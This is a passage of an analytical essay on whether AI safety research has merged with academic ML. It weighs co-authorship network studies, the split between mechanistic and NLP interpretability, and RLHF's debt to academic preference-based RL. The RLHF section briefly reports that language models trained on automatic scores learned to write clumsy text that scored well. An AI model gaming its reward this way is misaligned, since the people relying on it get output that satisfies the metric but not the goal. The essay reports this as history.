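More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single co-authorship network, in which academics and company researchers formed distinct but connected clusters. Universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers but were much less central, and the post describes the company laboratories as surprisingly insular. It compares AI safety to a trading zone, where institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining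 independent.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because of how the two students found the papers. They wanted to represent what practitioners see as the canon, so they started with landmark papers and then searched social media, the alignment forums and the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers. They compared the result with four expert reading lists. Adding papers by people who are already in the collection almost guarantees that the network will be connected. Roytburg and Miller had left out preprints partly because they thought any practical way of finding the relevant ones would have to follow the network's own links, and would therefore distort it.

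Commenters raised similar worries. One considered 200 papers very few, since the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 and several other fellowships publish lists of their own. Another pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, far more than the curated canon contains. Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion, which was why they had asked for feedback, and agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check. Thieser had avoided using keywords for fear of distorting the picture of a fragmented field, and citations because it is hard to adjust for a paper's age or to know whether a citation is approving.

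Thieser promised a follow-up with corrected networks once the post's feedback form had been open for a month, but none appears to have been published. Thieser also hoped to add a comparison field, either research on AI capabilities or another technology with close ties to industry. Without one, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually well connected or similar to other parts of computer science.

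### When one paper has 96 authors

Large author lists are a particular danger in a collection like this one, which has nine distinct authors per paper, compared with about three in Roytburg and Miller's. Some of the difference arises because small collections contain fewer repeat authors, but the AI safety canon also includes many papers by big company teams and broad coalitions.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is an extreme case. It lists 96 authors, which makes 4,560 pairs of co-authors. The list includes Stuart Russell and the NLP professors Percy Liang and Pascale Fung. Many of the others were advisers, some nominated by governments, who may never have exchanged drafts with one another.

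A made-up example shows how much one such document can lower homophily. Suppose that alignment researchers as a group have written 200 papers and academics have written another 200. Each paper has four authors, no two people have written together more than once, and no paper has authors from both groups. There are 2,400 ties, and homophily is 100%. A new report with 48 authors from each group then adds 2,256 ties within the groups and 2,304 between them. Homophily falls to 67%, although only one of the 401 publications has authors from both groups.

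To limit such effects, the 200-paper study weights a tie by $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of authors. It attributes this formula to the physicist Mark Newman, but Newman's own weight is $1/(n-1)$. The difference is easy to see by adding up the weight that one author receives from one paper:

$$(n-1) \times \frac{1}{n-1} = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (n-1) \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \sqrt{n-1}$$

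Newman's formula gives every author a total weight of 1 from a paper, however many people wrote it, but with the square root the total grows with the number of authors. An author gets 1.7 from a four-person paper and 9.7 from the 96-person report, nearly six times as much, even though the larger team may have had far less contact with each other.

| Weight of each tie | Total from one four-author paper | Total from the 96-author report | Homophily in the example |
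|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6 | 4,560 | 67% |
| $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ | 3.5 | 468 | 87% |
| $1/(n-1)$ | 2 | 48 | 97% |

Square-root weighting is a compromise that counts joining a large team for more than joining a small one. That isn't absurd, but it gives the report as much influence as 135 ordinary papers, compared with 24 under Newman's weighting.

Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network however the ties between them are weighted, because even a weak tie connects two people. A single paper with a long author list can join dozens of people to the main network if one of them has another paper with someone already in it. Removing the papers with the longest author lists and measuring the network again would show how much the result depends on them.

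For its map of institutions, the study used a different weight, the logarithm of one plus the number of possible author pairs between two institutions. Five authors from each of two institutions give a weight of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. This weight limits the influence of big teams much better. If two institutions supplied 48 authors each, their tie would weigh only about eleven times as much as a tie from a two-person paper.

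### People with more than one affiliation

According to the 200-paper study, a small group of researchers who had worked at several kinds of institution connected the co-authorship network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of this group had changed jobs in mid-career, and a minority were graduate students who left for a company or non-profit after their first papers.

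These figures are consistent only if about 300 authors or fewer scored above the 75th percentile for betweenness. A full quarter of the 1,815 authors would be about 450 people, and 60% of those would be 270, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. A group of 300 or fewer is quite possible, because anyone with a single paper has a betweenness of zero. Their co-authors are all linked to one another already, so no shortest path needs to pass through them. With so many authors at zero, the group above the 75th percentile can be much smaller than a quarter.

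This also weakens the finding. An author needs at least two papers to score above zero, and usually as many to show a change of employer. Movers would therefore be overrepresented among the connectors even if changing jobs did nothing to connect people. It would be fairer to compare movers with authors who wrote as many papers but did not change employers.

Still, researchers who move between universities and companies plausibly matter, because they bring old co-authors into contact with new ones. Academics are also the obvious recruits for company alignment teams. Holding university and company posts at once seems to be much rarer. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a study of 22 million scientific articles, which found that few researchers with multiple affiliations were at both a university and a company.

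Joint appointments between universities and non-profits are easier to find in AI safety, but they are hard to classify. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a paper on using law to guide AI behaviour, has 17 authors, five of whom list two affiliations. One of them, Lewis Hammond, lists both the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Oxford. A study would count his ties to co-authors at Harvard and Stanford as links between sectors if it coded him as non-profit, but not if it coded him as academic.

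Fellowships create a larger version of the problem. One commenter on the 200-paper study suggested that universities might look central because fellowships recruit mentors from other institutions. Thieser agreed that this could be an artefact, and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. The authors plan to check how common this is and to mark which connectors have links to a fellowship.

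Papers from MATS, the alignment community's own training programme, could seriously distort measures of convergence. Its mentors come from Anthropic and Google, among others. If a doctoral student spends a summer there and writes a paper with an Anthropic mentor, listing a university as their affiliation, the paper looks like a collaboration between academia and industry, even though MATS brought the two together and the student's professors may have had no part in it. Counting such papers as academic would exaggerate how far university laboratories have joined in alignment research. Leaving them out would also be wrong if the student later went back and interested the laboratory in alignment.

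### Company laboratories and universities

Nobody has directly measured how often alignment researchers write papers with other academics. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, so co-authorship between companies and universities is a rough substitute. There is plenty of data on this for AI as a whole, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies and concludes that joint papers have become much more numerous.

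Growing numbers don't show a growing preference for working together, partly because research teams have grown as well. If companies employ 30% of authors and teams form at random, 63% of three-person teams will include both sectors:

$$1 - 0.7^3 - 0.3^3 = 0.63$$

The figure is 88% for teams of six. A field could therefore produce many more joint papers just by adding authors to each paper.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 1,919, or 9%, had authors from both companies and academia. The share rose from 2018 until about 2020 or 2021 and then declined, so it doesn't point to a surge after ChatGPT. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese, and Microsoft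 Research Asia and Alibaba led among the companies, so the trend is weak evidence about the laboratories where most alignment researchers work.

NLP has closer ties with industry. Bosten and Kleinberg labelled the affiliations on 58,687 NLP papers from 2000 to 2024 and found an industry author on 28% of them. Only 3% came from companies alone, so about 25% combined company authors with others. The share with an industry author peaked at 36% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Companies and academic NLP researchers were therefore already collaborating often when alignment researchers turned to language models, though most of the company authors on those papers had presumably never worked on alignment.

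Both studies also fail to distinguish alignment non-profits from universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat every institution other than a company as academic, and Bosten and Kleinberg put non-profits in the same category as universities. A paper by Redwood Research and an NLP professor would count as purely academic in either study.

Of the studies discussed here, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering the relevant institutions. Its sample is 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities.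 This is consistent with the insularity that Thieser and her colleague found, but Strauss and colleagues give no figure, and their remark is about generative AI research in general, not safety research specifically.

The number of joint papers would be hard to recover from their published totals, because the company and university papers add up exactly to the whole collection. They must have either counted joint papers twice or assigned each one to a single side. They also recorded only one institution per author, choosing one of the eleven if the author listed any of them. A Berkeley professor with a part-time post at DeepMind could therefore be counted under either institution, but not as a link between them.

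When Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with only its share of each paper's authors, the totals fell by about two-fifths, so much of the work on these papers came from people outside the eleven institutions. This may explain some of the missing collaboration. OpenAI or Anthropic could collaborate widely with other universities, or with alignment non-profits, and still have few papers with the six universities selected for the study.

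The 200-paper study also reports an assortativity of 0.087 for its network of institutions, a figure that fits poorly with the picture of insular companies. Assortativity is 0 when similar institutions collaborate no more than chance predicts, and 1 when they collaborate only with each other. If "similar" here means in the same sector, as the post's discussion implies, universities, companies and non-profits collaborated across sectors almost as often as chance predicts.

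Both findings could be true. Thieser and her colleague ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to ties with well-connected institutions. A company will therefore rank low if it publishes most of its work alone or works mainly with small non-profits. Neither result shows how many of a company's papers have outside co-authors. Counting those papers for each laboratory and year would be a simple addition to the study and more informative than a centrality ranking.

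## Did the two interpretability communities merge?

Interpretability researchers from the alignment community and from academic NLP now share a name, many methods and some papers. They still run separate workshops, and nobody appears to have measured whether they cite each other more than they did before 2022. Interpretability is a natural place to look for a merger because it was the largest topic among safety papers at the main conferences and both groups had studied the insides of language models before ChatGPT.

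### Two histories

The fullest account of the split is *Mechanistic?*, which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe published in October 2024. They call the older academic community NLP interpretability (NLPI) and the newer one mechanistic interpretability (MI).

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. One of their main tools was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal numbers (its activations). Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

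Mechanistic interpretability (MI) began with research on image classifiers. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 in the Circuits articles, a series of online posts. At the time, most interpretability work on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification, but researchers had begun to doubt them. Olah and his colleagues instead tried to recover the algorithm a network had learned by studying its neurons and the connections between them. They used the word "circuit" for a group of components that together perform some task.

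Several of them moved to Anthropic in 2021 and switched to studying language models. One of their best-known discoveries was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it uses the B that followed an earlier A to help the model predict B next.

This approach was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in NLP it directly continued the existing community's work. Many of the newcomers, however, came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the risk. The MATS fellowship was one of their main routes into the field.

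Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers shared most of their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers advised against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP interpretability (NLPI) researchers did not know that the MI community was growing, and MI researchers may have taken NLPI researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

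### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The last column of the table applies each meaning to an invented case, a 2019 study in which NLP academics used probes to look for grammar in a language model.

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the 2019 study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that identifies cause and effect inside a network | Only if the academics also changed the activations and observed the result |
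| Broad technical | Any work on a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the MI community | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

The narrow cultural meaning depends on who wrote a paper, not on what it contains. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or alignment community, and to NLPI if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. This guards against mere relabelling, but it relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's knowledge of people's backgrounds and social networks, so someone else might sort the same authors differently. Their evidence is historical, drawn from papers, guides, workshop line-ups and social media posts, and they did not count citations.

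Activation patching shows how the cultural meaning took precedence over the technical one. Researchers give a model an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and save its activations. They then run the model on a version with different names, restoring the saved activations one component at a time. If restoring a component's activations brings back the answer "Mary", that component helped produce it.

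In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, classed activation patching as a mechanistic technique. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that other researchers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

### The complaints about rediscovery

Misplaced credit of this kind annoyed NLPI researchers when MI work began to appear at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, said a 2023 paper on reading and controlling language models' internal representations was important and welcome, but complained that it ignored about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, an NLP professor, joked that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again".

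A probe that finds grammar in a network's activations may have learned the grammar from its own training examples, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network. NLPI researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained models' representations. They responded by adding control tasks, using simpler probes, and checking whether changing the activations changed the model's behaviour.

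According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer MI methods have inherited many of the same problems. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In announcing a reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) warned that probes and sparse autoencoders can both give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

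The complaints are weak evidence of how common rediscovery was, because they are social media posts and nobody seems to have checked what share of MI papers omitted relevant earlier work, or whether other fast-growing fields do any better. Saphra and Wiegreffe discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda, which makes it less one-sided. They also found that popular MI tutorials often began their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022, which is a more systematic sign of neglect.

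By late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could point to some contact between the two communities. Established NLPI researchers spoke at MI meetings, and academics connected to MI promoted tools from linguistics. MI researchers had begun submitting to the general machine learning conferences but, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, not to the specialised NLPI tracks and workshops. An ACL rule on preprints had discouraged submissions to those tracks and workshops until ACL changed it in 2024. There were exceptions, such as a paper Nanda led at BlackboxNLP in 2023, which the 2026 challenge cites.

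A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) retold the dispute in *Unboxing the Black Box* and concluded that it had started a productive dialogue, with both communities reconsidering and combining their methods. That may be true, but they gave no figures to support it.

### How much has interpretability influenced NLP?

*From Insights to Actions*, a 2024 study by Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, has figures on whether interpretability research affected the rest of NLP, which is a different question from whether the two interpretability communities merged.

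The study's citation network contains 185,384 papers. It includes every paper published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. Of the ACL and EMNLP papers, 477 were on "interpretability and analysis", a broad category for work on how NLP systems behave or work internally.

The conferences had assigned only the original papers to tracks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the rest by title and abstract. Its F1 score across all categories was 0.61. It correctly identified whether a paper was about interpretability 78.1% of the time on one test set and 87.8% on another.

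That leaves room for a lot of error when most papers are about something else. If 5% of the papers concerned interpretability and the classifier was right about 88% of papers of each kind, it would correctly label 4.4% of all papers as interpretability and wrongly give another 11.4% that label. Mosbach and colleagues therefore also checked their findings using only papers whose tracks they knew.

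The citation success index is the probability that a random paper from one track has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. A few highly cited papers can't distort this index much, which is an advantage over average citation counts.

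Most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. This was not unusual, and chance alone would produce the same pattern for any small topic. Interpretability papers also had the second-highest median betweenness, behind papers on large language models. Well-cited papers tend to lie on more of the shortest paths between other papers, so this result may partly repeat the one on citations.

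Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP in spring 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all (133) considered interpretability important, and 60% of those outside the subfield said it gave them research ideas. Most thought progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, but interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, so they were not inflating the result.

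### Citing a finding without using it

To understand the citations, Mosbach and colleagues annotated the themes of 556 papers from the network. These were the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, and 456 papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. They counted a paper as drawing heavily on another if Semantic Scholar, the source of their citation data, marked the citation as "highly influential".

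Mosbach and colleagues chose 456 papers for their heavy use of interpretability research, and over a third of these proposed new methods. For example, some researchers took datasets that others had built to measure stereotypes and used them to develop ways to reduce bias in language models. This shows that interpretability research can lead to practical tools, but a sample chosen this way can't show how often it does.

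The 50 most-cited papers on other subjects are a better test of interpretability research's influence on NLP's biggest successes. They too tended to cite interpretability work, but 28 of them had no highly influential citation to it. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that such papers acknowledge interpretability findings but are probably not driven by them. For example, a paper introducing a new language model might mention that earlier models stored grammatical information in their lower layers, even though this finding had no effect on the new model's design.

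The other 22 papers drew heavily on interpretability, which is a high proportion for one subfield. Some of the 28 also had little interpretability work to draw on. HotpotQA, for example, is a set of questions published in 2018, two years before the interpretability track existed. The evidence fits a modest influence on NLP's most successful models and datasets better than it fits no influence.

Citations between MI and NLPI could likewise rise without anyone changing their experiments, for example if MI researchers responded to the complaints by adding a paragraph of older references.

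Mosbach and colleagues' study does not measure ties between MI and NLPI, because its interpretability category includes both. Its citation network also starts from ACL and EMNLP papers, so an MI paper could enter only through a citation link to one of them. The starting set leaves out BlackboxNLP, the main machine learning conferences, and LessWrong and Anthropic's blog posts, where much of MI appeared. Some survey respondents named MI papers or posts that had influenced their work, which is a small sign of contact.

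### The name has spread

Counts of MI papers show how widely the name has spread, although they depend heavily on the search terms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems. "Exclusion" means that a search misses relevant papers because their authors do not use the term or the work appeared on forums that databases do not cover. "Broadness" means that a search finds papers about mechanisms in other sciences. PubMed, a medical database, for instance, returned mostly medical research, including a study of brain tumours.

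Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, avoided the second problem by counting only papers at ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR. They used software to extract topics from the titles and author keywords of 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025. The table compares their count with Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches of Web of Science, a general research database.

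| Search | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science: "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Web of Science: "mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning" | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Web of Science: "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – |
| Five AI conferences: mechanistic interpretability as a topic | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |

Web of Science clearly misses many MI papers. It has 23 for 2024, while NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) reports that the previous workshop, at ICML 2024, received more than 140 submissions. Some of those submissions were presumably rejected or never published elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

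The number of MI papers at the five conferences grew 3.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. The conferences grew too, so MI's share of all papers rose about 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. Khanbayov and Kurban counted "interpretability" as a separate topic, which also grew, to 4.4 times its 2022 level. Their count therefore can't distinguish which of the 100 MI papers came from people new to interpretability and which came from NLPI researchers who had started calling their work MI.

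A broader definition makes the field look much larger. Mosbach and colleagues counted 160 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2023, while Khanbayov and Kurban found only 13 mechanistic interpretability papers at their five conferences that year. Measuring the growth of interpretability by searching for "mechanistic" would miss most of what the older community was publishing.

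Academic conferences now use the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's view that academics had not broadly adopted it. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability first among their topics, ahead of probing. CVPR hosted a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), which included a paper on generating medical images.

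The word "mechanistic" may also be losing its cultural meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and tests cause and effect by intervening on them. That definition applies whether the researchers came from a MATS fellowship or an NLP department.

The two communities have therefore largely merged in name. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that NLPI researchers had practical reasons to adopt the MI label, since students were excited by MI and charities linked to effective altruism had given the field millions in grants. A laboratory could adopt the label for these reasons without reading any Alignment Forum posts, so the shared name is weak evidence that the communities have merged in other ways.

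### Separate workshops with overlapping programmes

The communities have kept their own main workshops. MI researchers held workshops at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025, and ICML again in July 2026. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report more than 600 attendees at the 2025 workshop. BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled its ninth meeting for October 2026, alongside EMNLP.

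None of the seven organisers of BlackboxNLP in 2025 was among the thirteen organisers of that year's MI workshop. This is not strong evidence of separation, because two committees of those sizes drawn at random from a single community of 500 people would share only 0.18 members on average, and most such pairs would share none. And in 2024, the MI workshop's organisers included Mor Geva, an academic who works on NLP interpretability and co-wrote *From Insights to Actions*.

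In 2025, BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions of all kinds and accepted 28 full papers. Only four of the 28 had "mechanistic", "circuit" or "sparse autoencoder" in their titles. Others covered prepositional phrases, plural pronouns and Chinese classifiers, which reflect the older community's interest in linguistics. Counting titles understates the overlap, since BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* also includes abstracts on steering models and editing individual neurons, but MI had not taken over the workshop.

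BlackboxNLP also ran a competition on MI methods. It used the benchmark from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which tests how well researchers can find the parts of a language model that perform a task. In one half, teams proposed sets of these parts, called circuits. The organisers replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from an altered sentence and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right answer. In the other half, teams tried to find where a model stored a given concept.

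*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams entered, with ten methods between them. One team included Arad and Belinkov, who were also workshop organisers. The competition shows that some NLP researchers had taken up an MI problem seriously enough to improve on existing methods, but it is not much evidence that MI researchers had started coming to BlackboxNLP.

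Smaller meetings may do more to mix the communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe mentioned that NLPI researchers spoke at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, which returned for a second year at Northeastern University in Boston (NEMI, 2025). Citation databases capture little of the contact at such meetings. The ICML workshop is also non-archival (it does not formally publish its papers), so work presented there can later count as another venue's publication.

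On present evidence, the venues have not merged. NLPI's main workshop has opened to MI work, but MI's largest gatherings are still attached to the general machine learning conferences.

### People who work on both sides

Joint papers are easy to find. For example, the NLP researcher Michael Hanna wrote Circuit-Tracer, software for finding circuits, with Mateusz Piotrowski and two members of Anthropic's circuit-tracing team, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen. The software makes a method from an alignment-oriented company easier for anyone to use, and the team introduced it in a 2025 paper at BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop.

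MIB is another joint effort. Its contributors include Aaron Mueller, who helps organise BlackboxNLP; Atticus Geiger, who helps organise the MI workshop; and Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the history of the split. On this benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders, then one of MI's favourite tools, did no better than a model's ordinary neurons at locating concepts.

But whether MIB counts as a link between the communities depends on how one classifies Geiger. His workshop role suggests MI. Yet he has written papers with the Stanford NLP professor Christopher Potts, and was among the first to use activation patching on neural networks, before most of the MI community started working on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify people by how they entered the field. By that rule he may belong to NLPI, which would place MIB within one community.

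The largest collaboration produced Barez and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026. Its 27 authors include Fazl Barez, who has helped organise mechanistic interpretability workshops, and Saphra, Geva and several other academics with long records in NLP interpretability. In their history of the field, they write that previously scattered communities increasingly converged under the name mechanistic interpretability.

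Saphra put her name to that sentence two years after describing a critical divide, but the sentence refers to early work in NLP and computer vision and does not mention the alignment community. The survey also gives no count of joint papers or citations to support the claim, and its long author list could distort a small co-authorship network.

Barez and colleagues also describe a current disagreement among MI researchers. Some want tools that make models safer without a full understanding of how the models work, while others think complete understanding is worth a large investment. The ICML 2026 workshop planned to debate this. If it becomes the main division in the field, researchers from NLP departments and alignment organisations could be on the same side.

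These examples show that people from the two communities collaborate, sometimes on central problems, but they can't show how common this is. Nobody appears to have built a co-authorship network of interpretability researchers with fixed community labels and compared the amount of co-authorship between the communities with what would be expected by chance.

### Do they cite each other?

Reference lists from recent work suggest that the two communities are less ignorant of each other's research than they used to be, at least among people who work on the same problems. Two examples illustrate this, though they are not closely matched.

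*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several methods of finding circuits. It cites NLP studies that used causal methods to study gender bias and grammatical agreement in language models. It also cites well-known MI work, including the study that introduced the problem of Mary, John and the apple, and a paper on circuits made from sparse features.

On the MI side, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out an agenda for the whole field. It cites a method for adjusting a model's internal representations, from a Stanford team that includes the NLP professors Dan Jurafsky, Christopher Manning and Potts. It also cites an Alignment Forum post about breaking down one part of a model's attention mechanism. But agenda papers cite more widely than ordinary research, so this may not be typical of MI.

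Forum posts have also gained some standing in NLP. Two of the seven references in the 2026 reproducibility challenge at BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop, are LessWrong posts. One reports that sparse autoencoders make worrying errors, and the other that a newer tool for describing activations is hard to use. In both posts, researchers in the MI community criticize MI methods, and the workshop was inviting academics to build on such work.

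Barez and colleagues do the most to credit earlier work. They trace probing to 2015 and sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding, and they compare modern circuits with attempts in the early 1990s to extract simple programs from neural networks. This answers much of the complaint that MI ignored its predecessors. But their survey is long enough to cover history, and several of its authors did some of the earlier work themselves. A short MI paper on probes could still omit the studies that showed how probes mislead.

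It is therefore still unknown whether the two communities' citations have merged, and even a careful count would be hard to interpret. Muntakim and colleagues found NLP comparatively isolated from both machine learning and computer vision. MI researchers publish mainly at machine learning conferences and NLPI researchers at ACL conferences, so a low rate of citation between them could reflect the wider separation between those fields rather than any remaining disagreement over interpretability.

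## Did learning from human preferences join alignment to academic RL and NLP?

Alignment and academic machine learning are most likely to have merged around reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because alignment researchers, RL academics and NLP researchers all use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes it as combining the histories of "once-distanced fields". That is a fair description of the ideas, but it is much less clear whether the research communities have merged. Nobody appears to have published a count of which fields cite the founding papers of RLHF, or of how often RLHF researchers cite the older academic work on learning from preferences.

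### An academic idea at a larger scale

RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning rewards to what happened in each clip. If the rewards add up to $r_1$ for the first clip and $r_2$ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

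$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the two clips have equal predicted rewards, the network predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. An ordinary RL algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

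Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked the problem to Bostrom's and Russell's concerns about misaligned AI. But they credited the idea to a "long line of work" on RL from human ratings or rankings, listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues.

The main contribution of Christiano and colleagues was scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked with simple systems and asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues worked with far more complex systems and asked people to compare short clips, so they collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. At this stage, alignment researchers were borrowing from academic RL and crediting it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for alignment,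 also cites earlier academic work on preference-based RL.

They gave it less credit once RLHF reached chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's alignment team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers, then trained GPT-3 on both. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave anyone building a language model a reason to use RLHF, whatever they thought about AI risk.

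Ouyang and colleagues' review of related work traced RLHF to the 2017 paper and a 2018 successor, and mentioned none of the earlier preference-based RL. A researcher who cites only the same sources adds to the alignment community's citations but not to those of the earlier academics. Counts of citations to the founding papers can therefore exaggerate how much academic ML has borrowed from alignment, since part of the idea came from academic ML. Some later writers do credit the earlier work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, presents RLHF as building on preference-based RL.

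### What did NLP contribute?

NLP researchers had been training models with rewards for years. According to Gehrmann's history, researchers in translation and summarisation used RL to raise automatic scores, such as the overlap between a model's words and a human's. Models soon learned to write clumsy text that scored well, a form of reward hacking. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers, mainly from ACL's archive and arXiv, and found that NLP had a tradition of using human feedback before large language models.

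Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper cited nine papers that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and other language tasks, so Gehrmann's complaint that it cited none of the literature on RL for generating text is too strong. One of the nine, on training translation models with RL, also appears in Gehrmann's account of the neglected literature. Ryan Lowe, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, had written that paper with Yoshua Bengio and other academics. RLHF for chatbots therefore had at least one author from the start who linked it to academic RL and NLP.

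Gehrmann's citation data are better evidence that the literatures stayed apart later. Papers on reward models and papers on evaluation metrics rarely cited each other, and almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work on their own topic. Reward-model papers drew mostly on recent work from machine learning venues. In 2025 the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for those cited by metrics papers, so few could have been written before 2017.

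But Gehrmann identified work on reward models partly by the words "reinforcement" and "policy", so a citation to an old academic RL paper counted as a citation within the topic. The data therefore can't show whether the alignment community and academic RL had grown closer.

The gap with NLP has led reward-model researchers to overlook a useful tool. Gehrmann took a test in which reward models choose the better of two translations and tried an NLP metric called CometKiwi, which was three years old and tiny by current standards. On difficult translations into Chinese it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and into German it came within a point of the best model. But it is hardly a general replacement for reward models, since it did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from Chinese where GPT-4o scored 77%.

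### What citation totals can show

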